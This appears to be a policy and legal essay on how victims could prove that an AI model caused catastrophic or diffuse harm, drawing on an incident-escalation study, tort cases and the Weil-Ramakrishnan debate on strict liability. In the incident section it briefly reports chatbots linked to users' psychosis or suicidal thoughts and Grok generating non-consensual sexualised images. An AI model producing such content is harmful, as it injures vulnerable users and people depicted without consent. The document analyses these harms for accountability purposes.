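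Under the Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act, summarized in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a developer that publishes a model's weights would be strictly liable for the next five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use or modified version of the model. The developer could no longer avoid liability by blaming whoever ran or altered the model, but victims would still need to know whose model it was.

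### Sorting incidents before the evidence is in

Officials who have to respond to an incident quickly cannot wait for investigators to seize computers and do reruns. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed an eight-step scheme for deciding which AI incidents need international attention, and tried it on ten documented incidents. The scheme classifies each incident as escalate, alert or discard. In the first step, the assessor judges whether AI was a causal factor and states how confident they are. Later steps cover factors such as severity, cross-border spread and whether the incident was a near miss.

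The scheme worked well for separate, serious events in which investigators could identify AI's role. In one, a Chinese-linked group used Claude Code to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure, and the event qualified for immediate escalation.

Gomez and colleagues discarded an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. The accused also already knew some toxicology, which is a reason to doubt that AI was necessary. But the lack of confirmation shows only that the assessors did not know whether the accused had used it. A later step in the scheme escalates cases of AI help with biological and chemical weapons before any harm occurs, but an incident that fails the first step never reaches it. For these weapons, a low-confidence "possibly" should be enough to continue, since checking a suspect's chat history takes little effort.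 They also discarded OpenAI's alleged failure to report the Tumbler Ridge attacker, because they considered the AI a possible means of detection and not part of the causal chain.

The but-for question could not be answered for individual interactions in cases of psychological harm to chatbot users or mass deepfakes. OpenAI had reported that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. At its peak, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. Gomez and colleagues grouped cases that shared a root cause and assessed each group as a single incident, and both groups then qualified for escalation.

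Grouping helps measure severity, but it does not establish whether the harm would have happened without the AI system. A million images do more damage than one, but their number does not show how many users would have made similar images with another tool. OpenAI's figure includes people who would have had the same symptoms without a chatbot, and nobody can tell from the total how many.

Gomez and colleagues' other proposal comes closer to a causal test. They call harms like these "standing conditions" because the harms continue at a low level with no clear beginning or end. An alarm triggered by their presence would never stop, so the researchers suggest watching for abnormal changes in their rate, severity or distribution, much as banks act when fraud losses exceed a set tolerance. Developers would have to agree on categories of harm and measure them continuously before anyone could set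 the levels that require a report.

Suppose the share of users with signs of psychosis rises from 0.07 to 0.10 percent after a developer changes its model, but stays at 0.07 percent among users who still have the old version. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the change of model probably explains the excess, which is about 30 percent of the cases among users of the new version. Without users of the old version for comparison, the rise could instead be due to a new way of counting or a change in who uses the chatbot.

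The method cannot detect harm that was already present when measurement began, because the baseline would include it. Gomez and colleagues also acknowledge that there are too few recorded incidents to establish reliable baselines and that private developers hold most of the data on users' conversations. For now, the method is a way to decide where to look for evidence.

### How courts ease the burden of proof

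Courts have long dealt with claimants who cannot get the evidence they need. According to the third Restatement, which Ramakrishnan quotes, many courts are lenient about causation when the defendant's wrongdoing is clear, especially if the claimant has gathered all the evidence they reasonably could. Juries usually give one verdict on the whole claim, so strong evidence of carelessness can make up for weak evidence of causation. Asking jurors about causation separately would make that leniency harder to apply.

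The heeding presumption applies when a defendant failed to warn of a danger. People struggle to prove that they would have followed a warning they never received, so courts let such claims reach a jury on fairly weak evidence. The presumption could help a chatbot user's family argue that a warning would have changed what they did. It would not help in the grid case, because no warning would have deterred the criminals.

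Presuming that the police would have acted on an unsent report would be a larger step, but courts have sometimes been lenient about proof of causation when a defendant didn't attempt a rescue. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a captain chose not to try to rescue a sailor last seen more than five hours before anyone noticed he was missing. The court awarded full damages, even though nobody could prove that a rescue attempt would have saved him.

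The Second Circuit's *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998) deals with the careless part of the conduct. Abraham (2013), in *Self-Proving Causation*, calls it the most "salient and provocative" case of its kind. Medical staff for whom the US government was responsible prescribed a woman twice the maximum dose of Danocrine. She developed a very rare lung disease and died. Too few people had ever taken such a dose for statistics to be useful.

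The court had to decide whether the drug caused the disease, and then whether the excess dose did, since a permitted dose might have had the same effect. On the first point, it relied on a specialist who had ruled out the other known drug causes and thought the timing fitted. On the second, it applied what Ramakrishnan calls the "causal link" rule. Under this rule, if conduct is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, the judge or jury may find that the negligence caused it. The defendant then has to produce evidence that it did not.

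In one of the court's examples, a vehicle without the required lights is in a collision at night. Its driver could answer the claim by showing that a full moon or bright street lighting made the lights irrelevant. In the grid case, if A's developer carelessly left out a filter, the rule would let a jury infer that the omission mattered. The developer would then have to produce evidence that it made no difference because B would have served the group just as well. The victims could therefore win when nobody can tell variant (a) from variant (b), but they would first have to prove that A wrote the program.

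Some courts have made defendants disprove causation. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in the claimant's direction, and nobody could tell whose shot had injured his eye. Each hunter was liable for the whole injury unless he could prove that his shot had not caused it. The same rule would suit an attack in which the program must have come from one of two developers' AI systems and both developers had been careless.

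Another Californian case, *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), shifted the burden of proof partly because of the parties' relative culpability. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California distinguished *Haft* because the *Sindell* defendants were not at fault for the missing evidence. A court could apply *Haft* to a developer that carelessly kept no logs. If the court also considered it careless to publish a dangerous model's weights in an untraceable form, developers would lose much of the reward for choosing a riskier release.

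### Market shares and asbestos

*Sindell* extended the reasoning about the two hunters to an industry. Judith Sindell alleged that she had developed a malignant tumour because her mother took DES, a drug for preventing miscarriage, while pregnant with her. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and a generation later she could not find out which company had made the pills her mother took. The court allowed her claim provided she sued the makers of a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each company sued would pay according to its market share unless it could show that it had not made the pills. Over many cases, each company would pay for roughly the harm it had caused.

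Justice Richardson objected in dissent that a company might have to pay even when it had probably played no part in the claimant's injury. He also complained that the majority had not defined a "substantial" share.

The case also bears on interchangeable AI models. Sindell alleged that pharmacists supplied whichever brand of DES they had in stock. If one company had never made the drug, her mother would probably have taken another company's version, so no single maker was necessary for the injury, even if someone had found the original bottle. The majority did not treat the availability of substitutes as a defence.

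Market share is a poor measure for most AI models because their safeguards differ. Suppose 100 attacks each cause $10 million in damage, and nobody can tell which of three models helped with which attack.

| Model | Share of all use | Share of attacks it helped | Bill based on use | Damage from those attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with strong filters | 50% | 10% | $500 million | $100 million |
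| B | 30% | 30% | $300 million | $300 million |
| C, with no filters | 20% | 60% | $200 million | $600 million |

A's developer would pay five times what it should, and C's would pay a third of what it should. A court would need to know each model's share of harmful use, which is much harder to estimate. The rule works better for companies that host copies of the same open-weight model, if their filters are similar.

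Ramakrishnan considers asbestos litigation the most important practical example of relaxed proof. People with asbestos-related cancers would have found it very difficult to win against any manufacturer under the ordinary but-for test, so courts changed the requirements radically, though not always openly. This approach would suit an attack like variant (d), in which the group used three models and any two would have been enough. The victims would not have to show which models made the difference. They would still have to show that the group used each model they were suing over, just as an asbestos claimant needs evidence of exposure, and that each model's contribution was more than trivial.

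The causal-link rule is probably the most useful of these for interchangeable models, because it makes the developer produce the evidence about substitutes. None of these rules helps a victim who does not know that AI was involved.

### Weil and Ramakrishnan on strict liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil would rather remove part of the burden. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he disagrees with van der Merwe and colleagues, who gave liability a secondary role to regulation. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, to which the law already applies strict liability.

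One of Weil's reasons is the difficulty of proving that the careless part of a developer's conduct made a difference. Suppose a developer carelessly skips a round of safety tests, and its model then gives someone advice that injures them. The claimant would have to show that the tests would have led the developer to fix the model or hold it back. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil thinks this may be hard to show because nobody can trace the causal chain through the inside of the model.

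Ramakrishnan replies that courts already relax proof of this connection, as in *Zuchowicz*. He also doubts that strict liability would stop judges from considering carelessness. When the evidence on causation was unclear, they might still consider it without saying so. Or, without a finding of carelessness to justify leniency on causation, they might dismiss more claims, though he calls this speculative.

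Weil's argument is stronger for skipped tests than for missing filters. An investigator can install the missing filter and rerun the group's requests without understanding how the model works internally. An investigator can also run the skipped tests late, on a preserved copy of the model. If they reveal the danger, the claimant still has to show what the developer would have done about it, and the developer's response to earlier warnings would be evidence of that. Both exercises require the original model, and rerunning the requests also requires the logs. A duty to preserve the model and logs might therefore help claimants as much as a change in the liability rule.

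Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about whether negligence law can deal with dangers that nobody could have predicted or prevented. Weil says it cannot, because there is no reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be negligent. If a court agreed, it would ask what would have happened if the developer had never released the model, and the claimant would no longer have to show what a particular test or filter would have done. Proving causation would then be about as hard as it is under strict liability.

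Under strict liability, claimants need not prove that the developer was careless or that the carelessness made a difference, but they must still prove that the model caused the harm. The Future of Life Institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence or a defect when only a few companies hold the evidence, yet its bill applies only to harm "caused by" a developer's model. Victims of the grid attack could ignore the missing filter, but they would still have to show that A wrote the program. In variant (b), they would also have to answer the argument that B would have written another.
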